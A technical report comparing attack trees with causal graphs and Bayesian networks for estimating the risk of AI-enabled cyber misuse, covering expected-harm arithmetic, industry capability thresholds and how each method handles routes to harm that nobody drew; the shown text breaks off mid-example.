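# Causal graphs and attack trees for estimating the risk of AI-enabled cyber misuse: which represents unknown routes to harm better

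## What an estimate of AI cyber misuse risk contains

An estimate of AI cyber misuse risk is a forecast of how much harm people could do through computer systems with the help of an AI model. Developers use these forecasts to decide how to release a model, and regulators have begun to ask for them. Because the model is new, records of past attacks are not enough to make the forecast. Analysts therefore write down how one of the model's capabilities could lead to damage and attach numbers to the steps. The two main kinds of diagram they use are attack trees and causal graphs. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into subgoals and then into basic steps. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. One argument for preferring causal graphs is that they capture ways of doing harm that nobody has thought to draw.

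### Hazard, route and harm

Risk analysts call the source of a danger a hazard and the resulting damage a harm. A route, or pathway, is the sequence of events from the hazard to the harm. Misuse also involves a threat actor, the person or group who intends the harm, such as a criminal gang or a state agency. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call drawing these routes "scenario building" and reserve "threat modelling" for cases with an adversary.

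In this vocabulary, a capability of an AI model is a hazard rather than a risk, and a high score on a capability test is evidence of a hazard. Suppose a model finds the planted flaw in 80% of the programs in a test. That score doesn't show how many criminals will get hold of the model, whom they will attack, how well the victims will defend themselves or what a break-in would cost. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which estimates likelihood and harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note two further problems with the scores: one benchmark may reflect several capabilities at once, and a capability of little concern by itself may become dangerous in combination with another.

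What a risk model ought to put out is an old question in engineering. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick answered it with three further questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, a likelihood *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk as a whole is the list of all such triplets:

(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …, (*s*ₙ, *p*ₙ, *x*ₙ)

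The first question determines which scenarios are listed, and the other two apply only to those scenarios. An analyst who leaves a scenario out has in effect given it a probability of zero without considering how likely it is.

### Attempts, success and damage

To get from the list to a single figure, take one route and one year. Attackers make *N* attempts along the route. Each attempt succeeds with probability *P*, so the expected number of successes is *N* × *P*. If a success does harm *h* on average, the expected harm for the year is

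*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) computes this product for each route and adds the results. Murray and colleagues split *N* into the number of threat actors and the number of attempts each makes per year. The split is useful because AI could change either number. It might enable people who could not attack before, or let experienced attackers work faster.

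An analyst can add expected harm across routes even where the routes depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. But if the analyst is unsure about *N*, *P* and *h*, and the three tend to be high together, multiplying their averages underestimates the expected harm. Expected harm also doesn't show how bad the worst years could be. When many attempts succeed or fail together, the worst year can become far worse while the expected harm stays the same. Murray and colleagues therefore run Monte Carlo simulations, in which they draw random values for every quantity many times and compute the harm each time. The resulting distribution supports statements such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y of damage in a year".

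An estimate of AI risk needs this calculation twice. The baseline is the risk from attackers who get no useful help from AI. The uplift is the change from the baseline that access to an AI model brings:

uplift = sum over routes of (*N* × *P* × *h* with AI − *N* × *P* × *h* without AI)

The figures in the following table are invented, purely to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Route | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
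|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, baseline | 1,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $1.00 million |
| A, with AI | 1,500 | 3% | $50,000 | $2.25 million |
| B, baseline | 10 | 10% | $2 million | $2.00 million |
| B, with AI | 10 | 15% | $2 million | $3.00 million |

The baseline is $3 million and the uplift is $2.25 million, of which route A contributes $1.25 million and route B $1 million. On route A, the number of attempts and the success rate each rise by half, and because they multiply, the harm more than doubles. If a regulator tolerates an uplift of at most $2 million, the model fails. But an analyst who had not drawn route B would report an uplift of $1.25 million and pass the model, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

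Real limits are harder to apply than this one. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. But SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, and the expected-harm formula gives a yearly total over many incidents, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

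How a developer releases a model also affects the estimate. Anterola and colleagues multiply AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers. The factor is below 1 if access is restricted, and it can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

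### Where the numbers come from

Good data are scarce for almost all of these quantities, including the baseline. Anterola and colleagues start from an early 2026 estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central figure. Part of the gap exists because the larger figure includes spending on defence. Because the interval is so wide, an uplift of 10% could mean an extra $10 billion in damage a year or an extra $100 billion.

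Analysts usually name the steps within a route using an existing catalogue, such as ATT&CK, which is maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK is a public record of the techniques attackers have used in observed attacks. It groups them under broad objectives called tactics, of which there were 14 in the version that modellers used in 2025. Murray and colleagues define a route partly by the tactics it requires, and estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed at each. A shared catalogue lets separate teams use the same names for the same steps, but it covers only past attacks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, object that such frameworks were developed around human attackers with fairly stable habits, and lack the causal structure to trace how a given AI capability makes a given attack possible.

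A key risk indicator is a measurable result from testing an AI model, such as a benchmark score, that analysts use to estimate a quantity in the risk model, such as the probability of success at one step. Some indicators come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where researchers can test attack capability safely. Anterola and colleagues rely on a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. They consider it the best public proxy for the ability to run a long attack unaided, but not a direct measure of success in real crime. Every test on the range starts from the same point of entry, for example, whereas a real attacker has to find one.

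Analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities and ranges from specialists, to judge what a given score implies for a given probability. Murray and colleagues follow the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method. Specialists first estimate separately, then compare and discuss their estimates, and then revise them privately before the organisers combine the results. Each specialist gives a most likely value and a range around it. The procedure can improve any number on a diagram, but it does little to improve the diagram itself unless the organisers also ask what is missing from it.

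### What depends on the list of routes

No team tries to draw every route. Murray and colleagues sort the possibilities by actor, target and means of attack, then model the most relevant combinations, because they consider the full space too large and a representative part of it sufficient. This is reasonable, and all [published models of AI-assisted attacks](#) must make a similar selection. But the selection affects a good deal besides the total risk estimate.

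The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises its members to look along each route to harm for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers have most difficulty and AI would help them most, and to concentrate safeguards there. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to running "early warning evaluations" on the specific threats and scenarios identified in its threat modelling. If a route is missing from the diagram, it adds nothing to the estimated risk, and nobody designs a safeguard or a test for it. Without a test that might expose the omission, it is hard to discover from inside the process.

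### Company thresholds and the European code

Developers mostly publish thresholds rather than limits in dollars. A threshold describes what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards become necessary. According to the Frontier Model Forum, capability thresholds are the most common kind for cyber risk because capabilities are easier to measure than risks. The thresholds of the three best-known companies still differ widely.

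| Company and document | Level | Trigger | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High | The model removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against fairly well-defended targets or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | None |
| OpenAI, same document | Critical | With tools, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help; or it devises and executes novel attack strategies from a high-level goal | None |
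| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Cyber uplift level 1 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None | None | None |

Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, and so to attempts, success and damage, while OpenAI's two levels refer only to what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. The classification is not quite settled, since the Frontier Model Forum lists Google DeepMind's threshold among the capability thresholds, but the reading of Anterola and colleagues fits the wording better because nobody could apply the threshold without some estimate of harm. Google DeepMind analyses the "main foreseeable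 paths" from a model to severe harm, and sets each level at the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to follow them. The framework does not include the cyber paths, so an outsider cannot check which ones the company foresaw. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, still uses this scheme to assess a new model.

Anthropic's row is blank because version 3.0 of its policy dropped the cyber category. An earlier version described a worrying level of cyber capability but left the exact threshold open. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic still evaluates its models for cyber capability, but the policy doesn't commit it to act at a particular point. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that a separate Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, does sort AI-enabled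 cyber offences into tiers of risk. They argue that thresholds across the industry typically aren't grounded in specific threat models and are only weakly linked to evidence.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The company explained the designation in terms of the first alternative in the definition, the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. The second alternative, novel strategies, is more relevant to drawing routes. An analyst who builds routes from a catalogue of observed attacks can include new combinations of known steps, but the catalogue will not contain a new kind of strategy. OpenAI's definition of the highest danger therefore includes attacks that may not have been listed by anyone. The definition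 may change, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that goes beyond the current framework, and in late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer safety practices.

European rules come closer to calling explicitly for a risk model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most advanced models, it calls for systemic risk modelling (Measure 3.3) and systemic risk estimation. Jackson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that specialists have no consensus on what they are. A developer that signs the Code must therefore choose how to represent the routes to harm, and could defend either an attack tree or a causal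 graph.

Expected harm is a sum over routes, so the total omits harm from any route missing from the list, however carefully experts have estimated the numbers for the others. The choice between an attack tree and a causal graph would matter less if the list were complete. Since it may not be, this report compares how the two methods account for missing routes.

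## Attack trees: structure, calculation and assumptions

The root of an attack tree, usually drawn at the top, is the attacker's goal. The leaves are the basic steps, which the analyst sees no need to divide further. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier introduced the term "attack tree", and his magazine article *Attack Trees* (1999) remains the usual starting point, but the idea is older. According to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), the first graphical models of attacks were the threat logic trees that Weiss introduced in 1991, and engineers were already drawing similar trees to study accidents.

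Every subgoal has a gate, which shows how the branches below it combine. The attacker needs only one of the branches at an OR gate, but all of them at an AND gate.

### The cheapest way to open a safe

Schneier's example is a burglar who wants to open a safe. Schneier had already worked through it in a 1998 patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, which gives every leaf a cost and a chance of success. He made up all the numbers for illustration. In the table, rows without a gate are leaves and hold his values, and rows with a gate hold values calculated from the leaves.

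| Goal or step | Gate | Lowest cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the safe | OR | $10,000 | 98% |
| 1. Learn the combination | OR | $20,000 | 67% |
| 1.1. Find it written down | | $75,000 | 30% |
| 1.2. Get it from someone who knows it | OR | $20,000 | 52% |
| 1.2.1. Bribe the person | | $60,000 | 25% |
| 1.2.2. Blackmail the person | | $100,000 | 15% |
| 1.2.3. Threaten the person | | $20,000 | 15% |
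| 1.2.4. Eavesdrop | AND | $60,000 | 12% |
| 1.2.4.1. Listen to a conversation | | $20,000 | 60% |
| 1.2.4.2. Get someone to say the combination | | $40,000 | 20% |
| 2. Pick the lock | | $30,000 | 70% |
| 3. Cut the safe open | | $10,000 | 80% |
| 4. Get the installer to fit it badly | | $100,000 | 15% |

Calculating the cheapest attack starts at the deepest gate and works up to the root, adding the costs at each AND gate and taking the minimum at each OR gate. Eavesdropping needs both a way to listen ($20,000) and a way to get the combination said aloud ($40,000), so it costs $60,000. A burglar can choose between eavesdropping and three other ways to get the combination from someone who knows it, and the cheapest of the four is threats at $20,000. Threats also cost less than finding the combination written down, so learning the combination costs $20,000. At the root, the cheapest attack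 is cutting the safe open for $10,000.

The owner can use the tree to work out what a precaution would achieve. If thicker walls make cutting impossible, the cheapest attack is to use threats, at $20,000, and a better lock would not raise that figure. An analyst can also drop the branches that an attacker could not or would not use. In the 1999 article, Schneier considers only attacks that need no special equipment. The cheapest is now bribery at $20,000, because the article swaps the patent's costs for bribes and threats. If the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, the cost of threats.

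### Chances of success and independence

Probabilities need different rules. Steps are independent if success at one does not change the chance of success at another. The chance that several independent steps all succeed is the product of their chances:

AND: *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

For an OR gate, the analyst works out the chance that every branch fails and subtracts it from 1:

OR: *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

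The OR formula also assumes that the branches are independent and that the attacker tries all of them. In the safe example, eavesdropping has a 60% × 20% = 12% chance of success. The chance of getting the combination from someone who knows it is 1 − (0.75 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.88), or about 52%. Continuing up the tree gives a 67% chance of learning the combination and a 98% chance of opening the safe.

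A burglar with time for only one attempt would choose the one most likely to succeed. An analyst who expects this takes the maximum at each OR gate, and the probability at the root falls to 80%, the chance of cutting the safe open. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) describes the maximum as the common reading of an OR gate when analysts look for the attack most likely to succeed. The diagram doesn't show which reading its maker intended, so two competent people can get 80% and 98% from the same tree and leaf values.

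A third published rule, which is usually wrong, adds the probabilities at an OR gate. Schneier's patent uses this rule, and *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) gives it as the usual choice. Addition is exact only when no two branches can both succeed. With the patent's figures, the probabilities of picking the lock and cutting the safe open alone add up to 150%. Schneier also gives the general formula for two branches, which subtracts the overlap: *P*(A or B) = *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A and B).

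Whether the steps are independent matters more than the choice of rule. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time. If they are independent, both succeed 25% of the time and at least one succeeds 75% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, both figures are 50%. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would therefore make the AND gate look too hard for the attacker and the OR gate too easy. Such dependence often comes from a common cause, a variable that influences several others. For example, a careless owner might leave the combination on a note and also mention it on the telephone. Similarly, a more capable AI model could raise an attacker's chances at many steps at once. An ordinary attack tree cannot represent a common cause, but analysts can include one by translating the tree into a Bayesian network.

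The calculation can also go wrong when one step serves two branches. Kuipers (2020), in *Analysis of Attack Trees*, gives the example of an attacker who must both get into a secured system and know how to use it. A hired expert could help with both. If the expert charges $10,000 and the access code costs another $2,000, the attacker pays $12,000, but adding up the branches gives $22,000 because the fee appears in each. Kuipers avoids this double counting by converting the tree into a binary decision diagram, which branches on whether each step in turn has happened. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* lists as an open problem a general method for trees that have both shared steps and steps in a fixed order.

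### The list of attacks behind the drawing

Schneier explained attack trees informally and did not define when two different drawings mean the same thing. Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, supplied a formal definition. For them an attack is a collection of leaf steps that together achieve the goal, and a step that has to happen twice appears in it twice. A tree denotes the set of all its attacks, which they call an attack suite. Writing *S*(X) for the suite of a node X, the definition works upwards from the leaves:

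- for a leaf *a*, *S*(*a*) contains one attack, {*a*}
- for an OR gate over X and Y, the suite contains every attack in *S*(X) and every attack in *S*(Y)
- for an AND gate over X and Y, the suite contains every combination of one attack from *S*(X) with one attack from *S*(Y)

The nine leaves of the safe tree give eight attacks. Seven have a single step, and the eighth, eavesdropping, has two. "Learn the combination" isn't in any of them because it is only Schneier's heading for some of the attacks. A flat tree with the eight attacks directly below the root would have the same suite. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that two rewriting rules are enough to turn any tree into any other tree with the same suite. One rule absorbs a subgoal into the AND gate above it, and the other splits a subgoal with several alternatives into separate attacks.

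The definition deliberately leaves out the order of the steps and any causal relation between them. Later versions of the notation restore the order with a sequential AND gate. In another of Kuipers's examples, a burglar has to open a window before climbing through it. But the basic attack tree is a compact way of listing attacks. These attacks correspond to the scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, and the leaf values help to estimate the likelihoods.

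Mauw and Oostdijk also establish when an analyst may calculate from the leaves upwards. The main condition is the distributive law from arithmetic, under which combining X with "Y or Z" must give the same value as "X with Y, or X with Z". The cost of the cheapest attack meets this condition, but the cost of defending against every attack does not. Suppose a goal needs step *a* together with either *b* or *c*, and that blocking *a* costs $2,000 while blocking *b* and blocking *c* cost $3,000 each. Working up the tree gives $2,000, since blocking *a* is enough. Working from a list of the possible attacks, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}, gives $4,000, because the cost of blocking *a* is counted twice. The result therefore depends on how the tree is drawn, even when the attacks are the same.

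Many analysts are interested only in minimal attacks, those that would fail if the attacker left out any step. Oliveira and colleagues explain these with a small tree for obtaining someone's PIN. An attacker can steal the notebook in which the victim wrote it (*n*), or can intercept transactions (*t*) that use weak encryption (*p*). In logical notation the tree is *n* ∨ (*t* ∧ *p*), which reads "*n*, or both *t* and *p*". The minimal attacks are {*n*} and {*t*, *p*}. Doing all three also succeeds, but it isn't minimal because the notebook alone is enough. A defender who blocks at least one step in each minimal attack blocks every attack in the tree. Here that means protecting the notebook and preventing either the interception or the weak encryption.

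### Similar diagrams

Fault trees use the same gates to model accidents and breakdowns, which Schneier describes as security "with entropy as the attacker". Buldas and colleagues note that users of fault trees typically work from the smallest sets of failures that cause the top event, rather than from the leaves upwards. Event trees run in the opposite direction, starting from one event, such as a fire, and branching forward according to whether each safeguard works.

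An attack–defence tree adds defences that can stop particular steps, and attacks that can defeat those defences. A kill chain is a single sequence of the stages in a typical attack. It has no OR gates, so it doesn't show the alternatives at each stage.

### A route that nobody drew

An attack missing from the tree is also missing from the suite, and therefore from every result calculated from the suite. In the simplest kind of attack tree, the analyst marks each leaf as possible or impossible. An OR gate is impossible if all its branches are. If the analyst has marked every attack in the tree as impossible, the result for the goal is also "impossible", even if there are other ways to reach it. Schneier states in the patent that the result is definitive only "if the attack tree is comprehensive".

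If the leaf values are right, leaving out an alternative attack can make the safe look more secure than it is, but not less. This is because adding a branch below an OR gate can only lower the minimum cost, raise the probability of success, or leave them unchanged. Leaving out a step below an AND gate instead makes the attack look easier than it is. Critics of attack trees worry mostly about missing alternatives, and they are right to when the tree is used to estimate harm, because that omission leads to false reassurance.

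The size of the error is harder to predict. If Schneier had forgotten that a burglar could cut the safe open, his calculation would have given $20,000, twice the true cost. If he had forgotten lock-picking instead, he would still have got the right answer of $10,000. That mistake would matter only after the owner had dealt with both cutting and threats, when the tree would put the cheapest attack at $60,000 although a burglar could pick the lock for $30,000. An incomplete tree can therefore give good results for years and fail only once the defences chosen with it are in place.

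Schneier's patent does allow for leaves marked "unknown attack" below OR gates, but the analyst has to guess their values.

### Knowledge, numbers and notation

Some people who recommend attack trees warned early on that a tree is only as complete as its makers' knowledge. In *Risk Analysis* (2002), an article in *Dr. Dobb's*, the software security specialists John Viega and Gary McGraw call attack trees the most methodical way they know to assess and rank risks. But they warn that an analyst needs broad knowledge of attacks to produce a tree "that even begins to be complete", and that exact numbers on the nodes are error-prone. According to Tänzer's *The Influence of Architectural Styles on Security* (2013), they also wrote in an earlier book that a tree does not account for attacks that are still unknown and that its risk values are largely educated guesses.

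Breaking a goal into finer steps may not make it easier to quantify. Buldas and colleagues found that small, concrete steps are harder to quantify in practice than large, vague ones, though analysts often assume the opposite. For example, a bank may have good statistics on how often criminals copy payment cards but few on how often they use a particular copying device. The standard calculation needs a value for every leaf and cannot use the bank's figure for the broader category. Buldas and colleagues therefore developed a method that accepts values anywhere in the tree, along with facts such as "this attack is more common than that one", and looks for leaf values that fit them. The method makes better use of the evidence about attacks in the tree, but it can't add attacks that the tree omits.

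Oliveira and colleagues criticise the attack tree notation itself, which they compared with an ontology of risk, a formal account of the kinds of things that risk involves and how they relate. The notation has no symbols for several of these things, including the vulnerability that makes an attack possible, the asset at stake and the people who would suffer the loss. A single root also implies either one attacker or several who share a goal, and only the wording of the labels can show which. Anyone estimating the harm from AI misuse needs all of this information and has to record it outside the tree.

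Attack tree symbols are ambiguous. A node may stand for a goal, an action, a state of affairs or an object. In one published tree for a SCADA system (a type of industrial control system), a minimal attack consists of the leaf "Database", which leads to "Incorrect estimates to customers" and then to "SCADA Compromised". It isn't clear what the attacker does to the database. AND gates are also ambiguous, because the steps below one may be parts of the subgoal or causes of it. The notation also comes with no guidance on how to divide a goal or how to check that the division is right. Oliveira and colleagues expect that two people who separately drew trees for the same scenario would produce completely different ones, but they did not test this hypothesis.

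Mantel and Probst (2019) consider the complaint that attack trees are ambiguous out of date, because researchers have given both the original notation and its variants a formal meaning. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Mauw and Oostdijk's definition determines exactly which sets of leaves count as attacks, but not what a leaf labelled "Database" refers to. Nobody can check whether a list of leaves is complete without knowing what the leaves mean. Oliveira and colleagues think that fault trees and Bayesian networks have similar defects, so their study is no argument for replacing an attack tree with a causal graph.

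### Review, reuse and formal checks

Defenders of attack trees can reply that nobody should treat the first version as finished. Schneier tells analysts to write down every attack they can think of, give the tree to someone else to extend, and repeat the process, possibly over several months. He concedes that they may still forget an attack, but few methods make it so easy to correct an omission once someone finds it. Under the patent's method, the analyst adds the new attack as a leaf, recalculates the root and compares the result with the old one to see how the discovery affects the security of the whole system.

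The other advantage Schneier stresses is reuse. He drew a tree for reading a message encrypted with the email program PGP, then included all of it in a larger tree for reading a message sent from one computer to another. Whoever builds the larger tree doesn't have to be an expert on PGP. But reuse also copies any gap in the smaller tree into every tree that includes it, and people without the specialist knowledge are poorly equipped to notice the gap.

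Attack trees are also easy to inspect. Each OR gate is an explicit list of alternatives, so a reviewer who doubts that the list is complete can name the missing branch and where it belongs. Viega and McGraw suggest having the whole team write every possible attack on a whiteboard, including attacks that the system's owner has already decided to tolerate. They also recommend bringing in outside experts, preferably more than one group, because people who built a system tend to overlook its faults. If one group misses obvious problems that the others found, its work is suspect. Comparing groups gives some evidence of how much each has missed, but none about attacks that no group knew. Inspection also works only if reviewers notice what is missing, an ability that psychologists have tested directly by removing branches from trees.

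In some cases a computer can check whether a tree is complete. Oliveira and colleagues describe several projects that begin with a formal model of the system under attack. The model contains every state the system can be in and every possible move between states, so each attack is a path through the states. Researchers can use the model to guide the design of a tree or to generate one automatically. The tree is complete if it covers every path in the model that ends in the attacker's goal. But Oliveira and colleagues object that this only moves any ambiguity from the tree to the model. If the modeller leaves out a way in, such as a cleaner with a key, it will be missing from the tree too. The approach suits a single building or network whose states somebody can write down. An estimate of AI misuse covers the computer systems of many organisations and the people who might attack them, and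 a complete model of all of these would be much harder to build than the tree it was meant to check.

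## Causal graphs and Bayesian networks: structure, calculation and assumptions

"Causal graph" can refer to three kinds of diagram, which can look identical because each consists of variables joined by arrows. The simplest is a map of what somebody believes influences what. A Bayesian network attaches probabilities to the variables, but its arrows need not stand for causes. A causal model, in Judea Pearl's sense, also predicts what would happen if somebody changed one of the variables. Estimates of AI misuse need such predictions, because uplift compares a world in which attackers have a certain AI model with a world in which they don't. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, warns that people easily switch from one meaning to another, because the drawing doesn't show which one its maker intended.

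### Maps of what people believe

Causal maps usually start with interviews. In *A Causal Mapping Approach to Constructing Bayesian Networks*, Nadkarni and Shenoy (2004) asked a graduate student how to decide whether to buy a used Honda, and drew each causal statement as an arrow. A plus or minus sign on the arrow shows whether the influence is positive or negative. For example, better fuel efficiency improves the car's performance, while greater age worsens it.

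When the interviewers showed the buyer the first map and asked for corrections, the buyer added three arrows, including one from the car's mileage to its performance. A missing arrow on a causal map is therefore evidence only that the person did not mention the link, not that the two variables are unrelated. Interviews with security specialists about AI misuse can leave the same kind of gap, which is no easier to see than a missing branch in an attack tree.

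The arrows that people do mention can also be misleading. Someone who sees a dent and concludes that the car has been in an accident is reasoning from effect to cause, and a careless interviewer may draw the arrow from the dent to the accident. People also describe indirect influences as direct. In one of Nadkarni and Shenoy's examples, the accident record affects the decision to buy only through the car's performance, so a separate arrow from the record to the decision is redundant.

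To correct these faults, Nadkarni and Shenoy suggest a follow-up in which the expert fills in a grid with every variable along both sides, entering a plus, a minus or a zero in each cell. With ten variables, the expert has to consider all 90 possible arrows. Attack trees have no equivalent check. But the grid covers only arrows between variables already on the list, so it can't reveal a variable that nobody thought of.

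### Joint probabilities and missing arrows

In a Bayesian network the parents of a variable are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A variable without parents has just one set of probabilities. To find the probability of a complete state of affairs, in which every variable has a particular value, the analyst multiplies one entry from each table:

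*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | parents of *x*₂) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". Nadkarni and Shenoy illustrate this factorisation with a network in which mileage and brand influence performance, and performance influences the purchase:

*P*(mileage, brand, performance, purchase) = *P*(mileage) × *P*(brand) × *P*(performance | mileage, brand) × *P*(purchase | performance)

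If every variable has two possible values, there are 16 combinations, and an analyst without the network would have to estimate 15 probabilities (the 16th follows because they add up to 1). With the network, the analyst has to estimate only eight, because some arrows are absent. There is no arrow between mileage and brand, so the formula treats them as independent. There is also no arrow from brand to purchase, so the formula assumes that brand makes no difference to a buyer who already knows how well the car performs. That assumption is doubtful, since some people pay extra for a name, and an analyst who rejects it should add the arrow.

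The assumption about brand is an example of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them gives you no further information about the other. This holds along a chain, such as the one from brand to performance to purchase. It also holds for two effects of a common cause. Two neighbours' lights may tend to go out together because both houses depend on the same power line, but if you already know the line is down, seeing one house dark gives you no new information about the other. The pattern reverses for two causes of a common effect. Mileage and brand are independent in the example, but if you know the car performs badly, learning that its mileage is low makes a bad brand more likely.

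Adding arrows to the graph weakens its assumptions but enlarges its probability tables. A variable with ten two-valued parents needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination, which is more than a panel of experts will estimate carefully. Analysts therefore often use a simplified rule such as noisy-OR, which needs about one number per parent.

### Two steps that depend on one capability

Suppose an attack needs two steps, *A* and *B*, and both are much easier for an attacker whose AI model has capability *C*. The network has arrows from *C* to both *A* and *B*. The following numbers are invented. There is a 10% chance that the model has *C*. Each step succeeds 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The steps are independent given whether the model has *C*.

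Taken alone, each step has an 18% chance of success:

*P*(*A*) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The chance that both succeed is 9%:

*P*(*A* and *B*) = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09

If an analyst assigned a probability of 18% to each of two leaves in an attack tree, the usual AND rule would give 0.18 × 0.18, or 3.2%, when the correct figure is about 9%. The usual OR rule would give 33%, but the chance that at least one step succeeds is 27%.

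The error at an AND gate grows quickly with the number of steps that depend on the same capability.

| Steps that must all succeed | With the common cause | As if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 3.2% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 7.4% | 0.58% | 13 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 0.019% | 313 |

With the common cause, the figure can't fall much below the 10% chance that the capability exists, because a model that has it will probably manage all the steps. Multiplying the separate averages leaves out that possibility. Real capabilities may affect the steps less evenly than in this example, which would make the error smaller.

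The mistake comes from estimating each step in isolation and then combining the estimates, but analysts can still multiply probabilities without making it. If testing has shown that a model has the capability, each step has a 90% chance of success and the product, 81%, is correct. An analyst can also ask experts how likely *B* is once *A* has succeeded. Success at *A* raises the probability that the model has the capability from 10% to 50%, which raises the chance of success at *B* from 18% to 50%, so the chance that both succeed is again 0.18 × 0.5 = 9%.

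In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, which they consider "rarely justified" because an AI model's capabilities tend to improve together. They explain that modellers accept this assumption because the number of pairwise correlations grows quickly, from ten for five parameters to 45 for ten, and the extra numbers may be too uncertain to improve the estimate. A Bayesian network can represent the dependence with fewer numbers by using a common cause. If ten two-valued steps depend on one two-valued capability, the network needs 21 probabilities, whereas a full table for the ten steps would need 1,023. This assumes that the capability accounts for all of the dependence between the steps.

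### Observing and intervening

A different graph gives the same 9%. It leaves out *C* and has one arrow, from *A* to *B*, with an 18% chance of success at *A*, a 50% chance at *B* if *A* succeeded and an 11% chance at *B* if *A* failed. Every combination of success and failure at *A* and *B* has the same probability as in the earlier graph, so records of those two steps could never show which graph is right.

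The drawings imply different results when someone intervenes. Suppose a defender makes *A* impossible. If the steps are linked only through the capability, an attacker who goes on to try *B* still has an 18% chance of success, because blocking *A* does not change the attacker's AI model. Someone who read the arrow from *A* to *B* as a cause would expect the chance to fall to 11%.

In Dawid's three-variable example, the networks X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all represent the same single fact, that X and Z are independent given Y. The direction of an arrow in a Bayesian network therefore has no meaning by itself. Dawid compares the arrows to construction lines in an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but don't represent any part of the house.

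A Bayesian network needs an extra assumption to be a causal model. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models*, the probability of each variable given its parents must be the same whether somebody observes the parents' values or sets them. An arrow from a light switch to a lamp meets this condition, because the lamp is just as likely to be on whether you find the switch up or push it up yourself. An arrow from the lamp to the switch does not, because finding the lamp dark is evidence that the switch is down, but making it dark by unscrewing the bulb does not move the switch.

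Pearl writes do(*X* = *x*) for setting a variable *X* to the value *x*. *X* then no longer depends on its usual causes, so to calculate the result, the analyst removes the arrows into *X*, fixes it at *x* and leaves the other variables' probability tables unchanged.

For example, suppose half of all firms have a skilled security team. A particular safeguard is switched on at 90% of these firms but only 10% of the others. The skilled teams also protect their firms in other ways. In these invented figures for the yearly chance of a break-in, the safeguard halves the risk for both kinds of firm.

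| | Skilled team | No skilled team |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on | 2% | 10% |
| Safeguard off | 4% | 20% |

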